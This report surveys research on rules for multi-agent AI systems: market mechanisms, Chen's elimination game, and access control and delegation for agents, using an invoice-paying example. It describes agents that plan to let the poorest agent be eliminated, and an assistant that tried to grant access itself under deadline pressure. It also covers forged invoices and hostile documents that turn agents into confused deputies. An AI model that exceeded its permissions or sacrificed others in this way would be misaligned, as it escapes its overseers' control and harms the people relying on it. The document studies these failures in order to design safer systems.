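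The invoice company faces the same choice. If its checker returns every doubtful invoice to the reader, an honest supplier may never be paid. If a rejection closes the case, the supplier has to start again. The program Fei and colleagues used includes an optional guard that forces approval after a set number of rejections, but with that guard the company would pay an invoice that the checker had rejected every time. Sending the invoice to the finance officer after the second rejection would be safer.

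The differences between structures were much smaller on ClaweBench, a set of 104 longer tasks, where each model's best and worst arrangements, including the single agent, were 8 to 12 points apart. With MiniMax, the Tang structure scored 44.9 and the single agent 45.0, although they had been 57 points apart on the short tasks. Kimi went from the weakest model to the strongest. Fei and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks test different abilities. But working alone, Kimi scored zero on 18 of the 23 short tasks and then averaged 47.3 on the longer ones, so something specific to the short benchmark, such as the format of its tool calls, may have lowered Kimi's scores there. If so, part of the gap between structures on the short tasks reflects which of them happened to avoid that problem.

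The experiment also changed more than the order of work and review. Every agent had a role prompt written for its structure, with a character, constraints and an output format. The Athenian voters, for example, had political leanings such as fiscal conservatism. The number of agents also ranged from one to ten. The scores therefore measure whole designs. A fair test of the gate alone would keep the same agents and prompts and change only whether a rejection could stop the work. Fei and colleagues describe a single run for each combination. One task is worth 4.3 points on PinchBench, so small differences there mean little, though a gap of 45 points equals about ten tasks.

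### Do agents respond to a mechanism as theory predicts?

Economists often choose a mechanism because theory predicts how participants will respond to it. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, tested such predictions in markets that match two groups, such as students and schools. Each market had five agents on each side, and GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash made the decisions. Hoshino and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance and ran 100 trials for each combination of market, model, wording and set of preferences.

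In deferred acceptance, every student submits a ranking of schools, and software applies to each student's first choice. Each school provisionally keeps the applicant it likes best and rejects the others, who then apply to their next choice. A school can later drop that applicant for one it prefers. The process ends when no rejected student has a school left to try. The result is stable if no student and school would both prefer each other to the match they received. Students cannot gain by lying about their rankings, because applying to a favourite school first never lowers their priority at other schools.

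The Boston mechanism differs from deferred acceptance mainly in that acceptances are final. A student rejected by a popular first choice may find the second choice already full, so it can be better to rank a safer school first. As theory predicts, many agents misreported their preferences under the Boston mechanism, while truth-telling rates under deferred acceptance were close to 100% in most groups of trials. In an earlier experiment whose instructions Hoshino and colleagues reused, only 45% to 55% of human participants told the truth under deferred acceptance.

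Deferred acceptance was more dependable than negotiation, but not always better. It produced stable matches in at least 86% of trials in every combination. When the agents negotiated in conversation and software paired them at random in each round, no combination produced stable matches in more than 60% of trials. Negotiation worked better when the students' side could choose whom to approach, and three combinations then produced stable matches in 99% or 100% of trials.

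The software guarantees a stable match only for the rankings it receives. If an agent submits a false ranking, the match can be unstable under the agent's true preferences, which is how deferred acceptance can fall short of 100% stability.

Theory predicted behaviour less well under top trading cycles. In this system, each student points to a favourite school, and each school points to the student it ranks highest. When these choices form a closed loop, the students in it get the schools they chose, and the process repeats with those who remain. Lying cannot help a student here either, but an agent may not recognise this. Gemini's truth-telling rates clustered between 70% and 90%, below its rates in a modified version of deferred acceptance where lying can sometimes help. GPT-5.2 was generally more truthful under top trading cycles than under the modified version.

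Wording also affected outcomes. Hoshino and colleagues presented formally identical markets as job placement, high-school admission or nursery allocation. They counted a match as efficient if no member of the proposing side could do better without another member doing worse. Across all the markets, efficient matches made up about 60% of results in the job version and 67% in the other two. The labels did not change the available actions or their consequences, so a formal description of the rules would not have predicted the difference.

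### From market rules to permissions

Most of these experiments changed interaction rules, such as the order of turns, the choice of partners and the sharing of reviews. Others changed approval rules (gates) or consequence rules (payment for code). The two posted-price markets come closest to testing access. They have the same timing and mirror each other, but only sellers can name a price in one and only buyers can in the other. Moving that permission from the buyers to the sellers raised the buyers' share from 14.3% to 83.7%. An agent with more permissions does not necessarily get a better result, although sellers that bargained harder might have reversed this one.

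A result about interaction rules can apply to access rules if both leave the agents with the same information and options. If the code market kept its reviews but no agent had permission to read them, purchases should fall about as much as they did when the reviews disappeared, because buyers would know equally little. The same reasoning doesn't apply to removing the payer's payment function, because that makes its payments impossible, and the market experiments measured only how often agents did things they could still do. Software also enforced the trading rules in Chupilkin's markets, and some conduct, such as the collusion between producers studied in *Institutional AI*, is harder to prevent that way.

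Search rules are closer to access rules, since a shopping agent cannot order from a business it never finds. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market where customers' agents search for businesses, question the businesses' agents and pay for orders. The models came close to the best possible welfare only under ideal search conditions, and their performance fell sharply as the market grew. All of them strongly favoured the first proposal they received, which gave speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. A marketplace could remove the reward for speed by collecting proposals and delivering them together, but the agents might then favour whichever proposal was listed first.

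## Is a rule that is safe with one model safe with another?

The most efficient trading rules in Chupilkin's markets depended on the model, but choosing the wrong rules there means only losing some trades. A wrong choice matters more when a rule decides which agent loses its budget, or which agent the software shuts down, after the group fails. In the report's notation, R₁ could be safer than R₂ with one set of behaviours b and more dangerous with another.

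Chen (2026), in *Institutional Red-Teaming*, tested this with seven models. Red-teaming usually means attacking a model to find its weaknesses, but Chen applies the idea to rules. As in the market experiments, the agents, their objective and their task stay fixed while one clause of the rules changes, so Chen can attribute any change in the group's results to that clause. The method could test rules about communication, delegation or voting, but Chen's benchmark covers only consequence rules.

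### Three agents and a shared target

Three agents hold 12 units of resources between them and have three rounds to build a common fund of at least T units. In each round, every surviving agent chooses how much of its remaining resources to contribute. The group succeeds as soon as the fund reaches T. If the fund is short after the first or second round, the rule determines whether the software eliminates an agent, whose unspent resources are then lost. If the fund is still short after the third round, the software eliminates everyone left. Elimination stands for a real penalty such as throttling or shutdown. The agents cannot talk to one another and are prompted to survive and become the richest.

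Suppose A has 1 unit, B has 5 and C has 6, and the threshold is 10. Everyone can survive, for example if B and C each put in 5 in the first round. But no agent can reach 10 alone, so an agent that expects the others to give nothing would expect its own contribution to fall short. The table shows what happens under each of Chen's five rules if nobody contributes in the first round.

| Rule | Whom the software eliminates after a failed first or second round | Result if nobody contributes in round one |
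|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | Nobody | The agents still hold 12 units and can reach 10 |
| Random | One agent, drawn by lot | The survivors can reach 10 only if the lot falls on A |
| Vote | The agent with the most votes | The survivors can reach 10 only if the vote removes A |
| Poorest | The agent with the least left | A goes, and B and C can reach 10 with their 11 units |
| Richest | The agent with the most left | C goes, and A and B have only 6 units, so the group fails |

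Under the poorest rule, B and C both survive the first round if they give nothing. Giving is risky, because if B puts in 5 and the others put in nothing, the fund is short and B becomes the poorest. B and C can wait for the software to eliminate A and then pay the 10 units themselves. Waiting spares them the risk of paying first, but it doesn't save them any money, since A might have contributed 1. Chen calls such an elimination "exploitation", because the survivors had enough resources to meet the threshold without it.

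There are 19 ways to divide 12 units among three agents in whole numbers, ignoring order. Chen combined each division with every threshold from 1 to 12, which gives 228 contexts, and ran all five rules in every context with each model. With four to six repetitions, this came to 33,924 games. Chen calls the agents running on one model a population.

### The safest rule depends on the model

Chen's main measure is fatality, the average percentage of the three agents that the software eliminated. The last row is for a simulated reference player, explained below.

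| Population | All-or-nothing | Random | Vote | Poorest | Richest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41 | 16 | 18 | 48 | 9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 23 | 40 | 76 | 71 | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0 | 15 | 32 | 34 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 13 | 13 | 16 | 29 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0 | 9 | 8 | 15 | 22 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 18 | 35 | 19 | 42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 21 | 47 | 46 | 58 |
| Reference player | 47 | 79 | 25 | 4 | 26 |

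Changing only the rule moved fatality by 22 points (GPT-4.1 nano) to 58 points (Claude Haiku 4.5), depending on the model. Some of this difference would exist even if the agents behaved identically under every rule, because a group that pays in the third round loses nobody under all-or-nothing but has already lost two agents under the other four rules. Those four rules all punish delay, yet fatality still differs by 14 to 39 points between the best and worst of them.

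The choice of model mattered at least as much. Under a single rule, the gap between the best and worst populations ranged from 31 points (random) to 68 points (vote). The safety ranking of the rules also differed between populations. All-or-nothing was safest for six populations but second most dangerous for Gemini 3 Pro. The richest rule was safest for Gemini 3 Pro and least safe for four of the others.

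If the richest agent can cover the shortfall alone, the richest rule gives it a reason to do so, because it saves itself and no other agent is removed. Gemini 3 Pro's agents often did this. But in the games that GPT-4.1 mini's agents failed, 55% of their first-round explanations were about how to avoid finishing richest. The agent at risk gave just enough to make another agent the richest, and the round fell slightly short. The software then removed an agent that still held 3.7 units on average, and the survivors could cover the shortfall in only 33% of these games, compared with 96% under the poorest rule.

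The effect of voting varied even more between models. GPT-5.1's agents held back resources to use as bargaining power in the vote, so in the games they failed, they contributed only 5% of the threshold in the first round. Each elimination then removed resources from the group and made the next failure more likely.

Chen found that the poorest rule sometimes tied for safest but was never decisively the safest in any of the 228 contexts or for any population. This is a good reason to avoid it when no test results are available. But it isn't always the worst choice. Claude 3.5 Haiku did about as well under it as under random elimination, and less than half as many of its agents died under it as under the richest rule.

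Upgrading a model can make a rule less safe. Replacing Claude 3.5 Haiku with Claude Haiku 4.5 would have raised fatality from 19% to 46% under the poorest rule, but only from 18% to 21% under random elimination. More capable models were not safer in general. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 were the only two models in the test that weren't their makers' smaller, cheaper versions. They were also the only two that lost agents under all-or-nothing, and under the poorest rule they lost a poorest agent in 87% and 86% of games, compared with 30% to 63% for the rest. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the results of an earlier study of seven model families are consistent with one. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) compared models under institutions that let agents pay to enforce cooperation, and found that reasoning models cooperated less consistently, or less and less over time, while traditional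 models kept cooperating.

### Naming the agent that bears the loss

To find out why agents under the poorest rule let the weakest one die, Chen deleted the sentence in the prompt that named who would be eliminated, but the software still eliminated the poorest agent. This test used only GPT-5.1, with four repetitions in each of 17 contexts. The table shows the rate of what Chen calls targeted elimination, which is the percentage of games under the poorest rule in which the software eliminated a poorest agent.

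| Prompt | One round | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Names the poorest agent | 81 | 87 |
| Doesn't name anyone | 22 | 65 |

In the one-round game, deleting the sentence raised average contributions from 29% of the threshold to 129%. Chen concludes that the naming itself, rather than the payoffs, drives the targeting. The sentence does matter, since nothing else changed, but it also gave the agents information. An agent that knows the software will eliminate the poorest can work out whether it is safe. Without that knowledge, it has a selfish reason to contribute, so a purely calculating agent could react the same way.

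Another of Chen's tests supports this reading. When Chen removed the dramatic language from the three-round prompt but kept the information, targeted elimination was 84%, almost the same as before. Changing the agents' stated goal had a larger effect, lowering the rate to 68% with a cooperative goal and 78% with a goal of survival alone.

The measure doesn't show motives either. Under the poorest rule, any failed first or second round removes a poorest agent, whether the others wanted to sacrifice it or were afraid of becoming the poorest themselves. Chen's evidence of deliberate sacrifice comes from the agents' written reasoning. In one game, an agent planned to contribute nothing at first so that A would stay poorest and die, then contribute all 12 units itself and survive alone.

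Over three rounds, targeted elimination came back to 65% without the name. Chen attributes this partly to agents working out the hidden rule from the first elimination. In 43 of 44 games, at least one agent did so in its written reasoning. However, Chen's appendix reports that most of the 65% was already settled in the first round, before the agents had seen any elimination. Chen also points out that waiting costs less when more rounds remain, and this can explain first-round failures without any inference. Inference can explain only what came later. (Agents that discover unstated rules also make it harder to separate rules from behaviour.)

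Hiding the rule can also do harm. Over three rounds, fatality under the richest rule rose by 29 points when the prompt no longer named the richest agent, because that agent was no longer told it had to pay to save itself.

### The Institutional Alignment Gap

A high fatality rate could mean that agents played badly or that the rule left them no good way to play. To separate these possibilities, Chen compares each population with a reference player, a program that isn't a language model. For a rule r in context c,

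IAG(r, c) = U_models(r, c) − U_reference(r, c),

where IAG is the Institutional Alignment Gap and U is the unsafe rate, here the average share of agents eliminated. A positive gap means that the models lost more agents than the reference player did. For Gemini 3 Pro under the poorest rule, the gap is 48 − 4 = 44 points.

The reference player chooses among equilibria, which are combinations of strategies where no agent would do better by changing only its own strategy. It picks the equilibrium with the most survivors and breaks ties by avoiding exploitation. To imitate mistakes, it replaces 10% of its decisions with random contributions. If the reference player does well under a rule and the models do badly, safer play was available and the models didn't choose it.

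The gap is much less useful for ranking rules, because the reference player's own losses range from 4% to 79%. A population has a positive gap under the poorest rule if it loses more than 4% of its agents, but under random elimination only if it loses more than 79%. Chen reports that all seven populations have positive gaps under the poorest rule and negative gaps under random elimination, but this pattern is due in large part to the reference player's losses. GPT-5.1 lost 40% of its agents under random elimination and still had a strongly negative gap. With GPT-4.1 nano, the gap makes the poorest rule look worse than the richest, although more agents died under the richest rule.

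The reference player's 79% fatality is also too high to be explained by random mistakes alone, although Chen attributes its losses to them. Three agents make at most nine contribution decisions in three rounds, so the chance of at least one mistake is no more than 1 − 0.9⁹, or 61%. The player's intended strategy must therefore lose agents in some contexts even without mistakes. Chen describes the player as a target for safe play, but every language model tested did far better under this rule.

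### Certifying a rule for one system

Because the results differ so much between models, Chen recommends repeating the test on each system before deployment and doesn't recommend any of the five rules for general use. The designers first describe the context, including how unequal the agents' resources are and how much of the total the goal requires. They then test each candidate rule with the exact model version they intend to deploy. Using limits they set themselves, they reject a rule if the group collapses too often, survivors exploit another agent too often, or behaviour is likely to drift too far over time. The rules that pass form a set, Φ(c, P), which is valid only for context c and population P.

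Suppose the invoice company gives three purchasing agents a shared savings target. Under the poorest rule, if they miss the target, the company takes away the budget of the agent with the least money left. The company could test this rule against an equal cut for all three, using the agents' real budgets and prompts. The reference player wouldn't affect the company's decision, because Chen's procedure calculates the gap but doesn't use it to reject a rule.

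The company would need far more trials than Chen ran in each context. If the true failure rate were 39%, six games in a row would still pass without a failure about 5% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that a rule fails in fewer than 1% of games, the company would need about 300 games without a failure.

Chen requires a new certificate after any change to the model, the prompt, the rule or how the system coordinates its agents. The designers must also reassess the context when resources change, and watch for penalties that keep falling on the same kind of agent. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety, recommends a similar check before every release, using tests built from past failures. It also recommends one after updates to memory or tool access. The survey acknowledges that this slows releases, and suggests stricter checks for high-impact tools than for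 read-only assistants.

Evidence from other games supports testing again after changing the prompt. Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, gave seven models, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, a pre-filled contribution they could change. The same model could follow the pre-filled amount closely under one wording and almost ignore it under another. Models followed it less when the wording emphasised their freedom to choose.

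*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) found that swapping the order of two listed actions lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 points. But changes that only rearranged information made a significant difference in just 8 of 71 comparisons, compared with 56 of 111 for changes to the content.

The effect of a prompt change also depends on the model. In *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026) had four agents make choices about environmental policy. In some scenarios, polluting paid best. Agents given descriptions of their roles and motives almost never settled on the polluting outcome, even when they were shown the payoffs. When agents were shown the payoffs without those descriptions, Qwen2.5-32B reached that outcome in 90% of runs, while Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B never did. These were small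 models in a single-round game, but a designer who had tested only Llama would have concluded that the descriptions made no difference.

Showing that a rule is safe with one model doesn't show that it is safe in a group that mixes models. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar game with newer models. Six agents each start with 40 units and can give 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If their contributions total less than 120, they may lose everything they kept. Groups of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the target, usually because every agent gave exactly 2 per round. When one Qwen3-235B agent replaced one of the six, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen usually gave nothing in the last round, and the others had not given extra to cover the gap.

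Longer runs can produce further surprises. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five simulated societies for 15 days with the same roles and rules but different models. Some developed stable governments, and one population collapsed completely. Agents running the same model also behaved differently in the society that mixed models. The study ran only one society per condition, so we can't tell how much of this was due to chance.

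### How far the results carry over

Chen's game is deliberately simple, with three agents, no communication and a single kind of loss. This makes it easier to attribute an effect to one clause but harder to predict what would happen in a working system. A company's agents can usually exchange messages, which can change what a rule does.

In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), five copies of a model each decide how much of 20 tokens to put into a shared pool. Grok 3 agents contributed something 4.5% of the time when they couldn't communicate and 95% of the time when they could, while Qwen Plus agents with communication reached only 62%. When the agents could communicate and also had a manager who could punish and reward them, Grok reached 100% and Qwen between 56% and 76%, depending on how the group chose its manager. Seyedin and colleagues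 credit the manager with most of Grok's improvement, but they compare the managed groups with agents that couldn't communicate, and communication alone accounts for nearly all of the improvement.

They also found that Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate fell from 55.5% in the silent condition to 31.5% when only private messages were allowed. But in a separate run of the same silent condition, Gemini's rate was 96%. If identical conditions can differ by 40 points, a difference of 24 could easily be chance.

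The context can matter as much as the model. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), agents who shared a fishery wrote and voted on their own rules. This raised the share of communities that survived intact by 22.5 percentage points when fish were plentiful, but the advantage disappeared when scarcity was fatal. Certifying a rule as safe when resources are plentiful might therefore be worthless when they are scarce.

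It is also uncertain how strongly newer models respond to consequence rules. Huynh and colleagues varied the probability that a group would lose its savings after missing the target. Four of their five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, gave about the same amount whether the risk was 10% or 100%, even though a group does better on average by giving nothing when the risk is below 50%. This doesn't contradict Chen's results, because Chen's experiment changed who bore the loss rather than how likely it was. But a model that ignores how likely a loss is may also respond less to who bears it.

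The naming result has the narrowest evidence behind it. Chen chose GPT-5.1 for that test because it had the highest fatality rate under the poorest rule, which left the most room for improvement. GPT-4.1 nano's agents lost a poorest member in only 30% of games under that rule, so no prompt change could have lowered their rate by 59 percentage points.

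## How is it written down who may do what?

Chen's consequence rules each fit in one sentence, but access rules take more space because they have to cover every agent and everything it might use. The basic way to write them down is an access matrix, a table with a row for each principal, a column for each resource, and the permitted operations in the cells. Part of the invoice company's matrix might look like this:

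| | Inbox | Invoice record | Supplier register | Payment service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | Read | Read, write | – | – |
| Checker | – | Read, approve | Read, write | – |
| Payer | – | Read | Read | Pay |
| Finance officer | – | Read | Read, write | Approve large bills |

A dash means the software refuses every operation. The matrix soon becomes unwieldy, since 50 agents and 200 resources make 10,000 cells, and every new agent needs another row. The word "pay" also doesn't specify the amount, the recipient or when the permission expires. Companies therefore use more compact forms, mainly roles, attributes and capabilities.

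### Roles, attributes and capabilities

A role is a named bundle of permissions, such as "payer", that any number of principals can hold. It has to include everything its holders might need on any task, so it can give them more than a particular task requires. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, give the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, where programmers store code in projects called repositories. To summarise the open issues in one repository, the assistant needs two read-only tools. A common type of access token gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can reach. A read-only token for that one repository would be safer, but the user's next task, fixing a failed build, requires writing code.

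Roles also work poorly when agents create other agents, because nobody has defined a role for a sub-agent that may exist for only two minutes. The easy default is to give the sub-agent its parent's permissions. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) found that sub-agents inherit these permissions in the coding agents Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI.

Attribute rules grant access according to facts about the agent, the resource and the request. For example, an agent may pay an invoice if its assignment includes that invoice and the supplier is in the register. When assignments change hourly, the company updates the facts without changing the rule. But the rule is only as reliable as the facts. If an agent can edit the field that records its assignment, it can give itself permission. A trusted program therefore has to supply the facts about the agent and any helper it creates.

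A capability is an unforgeable token that grants its holder a specific permission. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes signed tokens for AI agents. Each token specifies one agent, one action, one resource, one session, an expiry time and a maximum number of calls. Capabilities suit temporary agents because a parent agent can give a helper a narrower token without anyone defining a role. But permissions are spread across many tokens, which makes it harder to find out who currently has a given permission, such as making payments, or to withdraw it.

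Older capability systems also relied on each holder to protect its tokens and to narrow their permissions before passing them on. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) argues that a language model should not be trusted to do this and that software outside the agent should decide what access it gets. In Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's system, a token works only for the agent and session named in it, which limits the damage if it leaks.

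A system can combine all of these forms. The role sets an outer limit, attributes decide whether a particular request qualifies, and a token carries the decision to the tool.

### A policy for paying invoices

The rule for the company's payer could read as follows, in pseudocode.

```
deny every call that no rule below allows

allow payer to call pay(invoice, account, amount)
    if  invoice.status == "checked"
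    and account == register[invoice.supplier].account
    and amount == invoice.amount
    and (amount <= 10000
         or finance_officer approved this invoice,
            account and amount)
    calls:   1 per invoice
    expires: 15 minutes after the latest check or approval
```

Because of the first line, a new refund tool stays unusable until someone writes a rule for it. The limits on arguments matter as much as the choice of tool, since a deceived payer with unlimited use of "pay" could send any sum anywhere. A forged invoice with a new account number fails because the account must match the register. It would succeed if the checker had already copied the forged number into the register, so the company also needs a rule for editing account numbers. The approval names one invoice, account and amount, so the payer can't reuse it for another payment. The expiry time keeps an unused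 permission from remaining valid after the company drops the supplier.

The survey *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists five levels at which to apply least privilege: the tools an agent can see, whether the current step needs a tool, the arguments, the data that comes back, and what a sub-agent receives. The payer's rule covers only calls and arguments, so it would not stop the payment service from returning the company's whole bank statement with the receipt.

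Even short policies can contain conflicts. In Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's sample banking policy, permission to send money lasts 30 seconds, covers one call, and requires the agent to also have permission to check the balance. Their analysis program found, before any agent ran, that inconsistent conditions in the policy made one capability impossible to obtain. Without such a check, a company might discover the mistake only when legitimate payments stopped.

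General-purpose policy languages such as Cedar, from Amazon Web Services, and Rego, from the Open Policy Agent project, let software evaluate rules like these. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote their own language, which adds rules for delegation and for withdrawing an agent's permissions after suspicious actions.

Services also need a common way to exchange identities and permissions. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), discusses most of the standards in the table below. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* explains how token exchange applies to agents.

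| Standard | What it does |
|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 | Lets a user give a program access through a token, without sharing a password |
| OAuth Token Exchange | Lets an agent act for a user as itself, with both identities on record |
| Rich Authorization Requests | Lets a request name one action on one resource |
| SPIFFE | Gives a running program its own identity |
| Transaction Tokens | Aims to carry details of the authorisation along a chain of people and agents |
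| AuthZEN | Gives services a standard way to ask an outside program for an access decision |

These standards can carry the payer's limits from one service to another, but someone still has to choose those limits. Token exchange can record a chain of agents without narrowing what each may do (Muruaga, 2026, *Bounded Agents*), so narrowing their permissions requires a separate rule.

### How permissions shrink when agents delegate

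When one agent delegates to another, a simple formula keeps the second agent within everyone's limits:

effective permission = delegator's permission ∩ what was granted ∩ the organisation's ceiling

The symbol ∩ means the overlap, so the receiving agent may do only what all three allow. For a spending limit, the overlap is the smallest of the three numbers. If a parent agent may pay up to €500 and grants a helper €100, and the organisation caps helpers at €250, the helper may pay up to €100. The other rows change one number at a time.

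| Parent's limit | Parent grants | Ceiling for helpers | Helper may pay up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| €500 | €100 | €250 | €100 |
| €500 | €400 | €250 | €250 |
| €80 | €100 | €250 | €80 |

If the helper in the first row creates another helper, the new helper's limit can't exceed €100 either, even if the first helper tries to grant more.

Muruaga applies the same idea to whole sets of permissions. Each agent has a set of permitted resources, a set of permitted actions and a set of permitted data types. When an agent delegates to a sub-agent, the sub-agent gets only the permissions that appear in both agents' sets. Each agent also has a list of forbidden combinations of actions. A sub-agent inherits every prohibition on its parent and may gain more. Software outside the agents calculates the permissions and prohibitions, because a compromised agent could otherwise grant any permission.

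A limit on each payment doesn't limit the total. The parent could create ten helpers, each with a €100 limit, and they could spend €1,000 by making one payment each. In Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's system, a delegated token keeps the same action and resource, allows no more calls than its parent, expires no later and permits fewer further delegations. Those conditions only compare each child with its parent, so the software also needs to keep a running total to limit what several children do together. In Muruaga's model, whatever a parent has already used counts against a sub-agent from the start, and his proof that potential damage never grows along a chain depends on this.

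If an agent can delegate only what it may do itself, an orchestrator that assigns payments must have permission to pay, even though it never needs to make a payment itself. The orchestrator would then hold the widest permissions in the system. The company can avoid this by recording permission to delegate separately from permission to act, so that the orchestrator may assign payments of up to €500 but not make them.

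### When an agent uses a person's login

These limits don't help if the agent logs in as a person. Suppose the company gives the payer the finance officer's password to clear a backlog. The payer can now approve its own large payments and edit account numbers. The log records everything under the officer's name, so an investigator can't tell whether the officer was careless or the agent was deceived. Changing the password to cut off the agent would also interrupt the officer's work.

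This already happens. In comments submitted to NIST, the OpenID Foundation (2026) relays members' reports that AI assistants at private equity firms use partners' credentials to reach email and documents for merger deals. At insurance companies, agents make decisions on claims while logged in as human adjusters.

NIST rejects credential sharing in all contexts. In its post, NIST recommends treating each agent as a "first-class" entity with its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the identity of the user or system that operates it. It also warns against long-lived keys, because anyone who obtains one can use it, and against broad permissions, which agents may use in unexpected ways. NIST sees these as old problems that agents make worse, and considers existing standards a good starting point. It acknowledges that consumer services are harder to secure, because a business has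 little control over the agents its customers use and may not be able to tell an agent from a human.

The post is non-binding guidance based on public comments. In October, NIST followed it with ten design tenets. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the agency acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully satisfy all ten, and it plans demonstrations and a practice guide.

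An agent with its own identity can still act for a particular person. Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, explains how in the Help Net Security interview *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026). Each request carries both identities, the log records both, and the agent can do only what both are allowed to do. This is the delegation formula with a person as the delegator. Thakker recommends it for agents that do one person's tasks. An agent that does a job for the whole business, as the invoice payer does, should run under its own identity alone.

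### Separation of duty and the confused deputy

Sharing the officer's login also defeats separation of duty, which divides a sensitive action between permissions so that no single principal can complete it. In the static form, no principal can hold both permissions. In the dynamic form, a principal can hold both but not use them on the same case, so two finance officers could each submit and approve bills as long as neither approved their own. Thakker applies the principle to agents that manage computing infrastructure. The agent can propose a change, but applying it requires a separate permission and the same review as a human's change.

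Requiring separate agents to request and approve an action isn't enough if one orchestrator can start both and write their instructions, because it then controls the whole decision. The software therefore has to trace each agent's chain of delegation back to its origin and check that the two origins differ. Data an agent has read also stays in its context after it gives up access. In Parkinson and colleagues' design, an agent that has given up access to sensitive data therefore still counts as having it until the session ends and the system discards its context.

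Separation of duty can also fail through persuasion. A confused deputy is a principal that is led to use its greater authority on behalf of a principal with less. Suppose the helper with a €100 limit asks its parent, which may pay up to €500, to make a €400 payment. If the parent agrees, the payment passes every check on the parent's permissions. The helper has no permission to pay €400, but it has authority, in Miller and Shapiro's sense, to bring the payment about. The checker in the invoice company was also a confused deputy when it copied the reader's forged account number into the register.

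This can happen without an attack. Biometric Update's article on verified users describes a test of an assistant meant to file access requests. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant tried to grant the access itself. If the assistant used a shared administrator account, such an attempt could succeed, and the log would not show who had wanted the access.

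If each request carries the requester's identity, the software can apply the helper's €100 limit to the €400 payment. A forged invoice is harder to stop this way, because the fraudster has no identity in the system and the request appears to come from the reader, which is supposed to submit account numbers. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's system instead records where protected values, such as the recipient of a payment, came from. It refuses a call if the recipient appears only in untrusted content, such as a document the agent has read. But the designers decide which sources to trust, and the software can't correct a bad choice. If the invoice company marked its register as trusted while the checker was still copying unconfirmed numbers into it, the forged account would pass.

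Protective software can itself become a confused deputy. Some companies use a proxy, a program that keeps credentials, such as passwords, away from the agent and adds them to the agent's requests. Thakker warns that a proxy that adds credentials to any request will also do so for a hijacked agent, so the proxy needs its own list of permitted agents and destinations.

### Who can write permissions for every task?

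Least privilege requires someone to know in advance which permissions each task needs. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) describes this as an unsolved problem with two candidate solutions: administrators could write the policies, or software could infer them from the user's request.

Writing permission rules by hand takes a lot of work. If an administrator needed two minutes to set permissions for each task, 1,000 tasks a day would take 33 hours. This isn't a serious problem for the invoice company, because its tasks are so alike that the payer's rule covers all of them with different values filled in. But a general assistant may summarise a report, book a flight and repair a program in one afternoon, and no single rule fits all three. Leaving the list to users doesn't work well either, because they rarely say what is off limits, as *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026)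 points out. Asking users for permission each time also works poorly. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts.

Noyan replies that agents make the problem easier in one respect. Companies settled for roles because they couldn't set permissions separately for every task a person did. An agent's tasks arrive as text, so a program can read each one and predict which permissions it needs. Noyan tested this with 600 synthetic tasks for a fictional company with six departments. Each task had a label listing the minimum permissions it needed, out of a possible 15. The riskiest permissions counted for 3 points each, the least risky for 1 and the rest for 2, so an agent with all 15 had 31 points of exposure.

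On the 100 test tasks, limits based on the agent's department removed 27.9% of this exposure. Adding a small language model, trained on the other 500 tasks to predict permissions, raised the figure to 84.4%. The measure also counts the removal of permissions that a task needed, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. Under the combined system, 23% of tasks lacked at least one necessary permission and would fail or need extra approval. Before the experiment, Noyan had set a limit of 10% for such cases and a minimum precision of 0.90, but no version of the system met both.

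The small model, used without department limits, left an average of 4.9 points of exposure per task, of which only about 0.5 were unnecessary. It denied a necessary permission in 21% of tasks and granted an unnecessary one in 23%. Claude Haiku 4.5, given six examples and no further training, denied a necessary permission in only 11% of tasks but granted an unnecessary one in 42%. A company therefore has to choose between more interruptions and more excess permission.

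Automatic scoping also depends on who writes the task description. *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model* (2025) proposes that a language model write a policy for each new task, and warns that a malicious agent could word its task to get more access than it should have. This risk is greater when agents create other agents, because the parent writes the child's task and may already have read a hostile document. The organisation's upper limit on permissions then matters more than the permissions the model predicts, because the limit applies however persuasive the description is.

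Even an honest task description can be vague. The method in *Beyond OAuth* (2026) derives permission from the wording of the task, so it works best if the agent first replaces indirect references with exact values. For example, the agent has to turn "Pay our usual printer" into a request that gives the supplier's name and the amount. Otherwise, the server blocks the call or asks the user.

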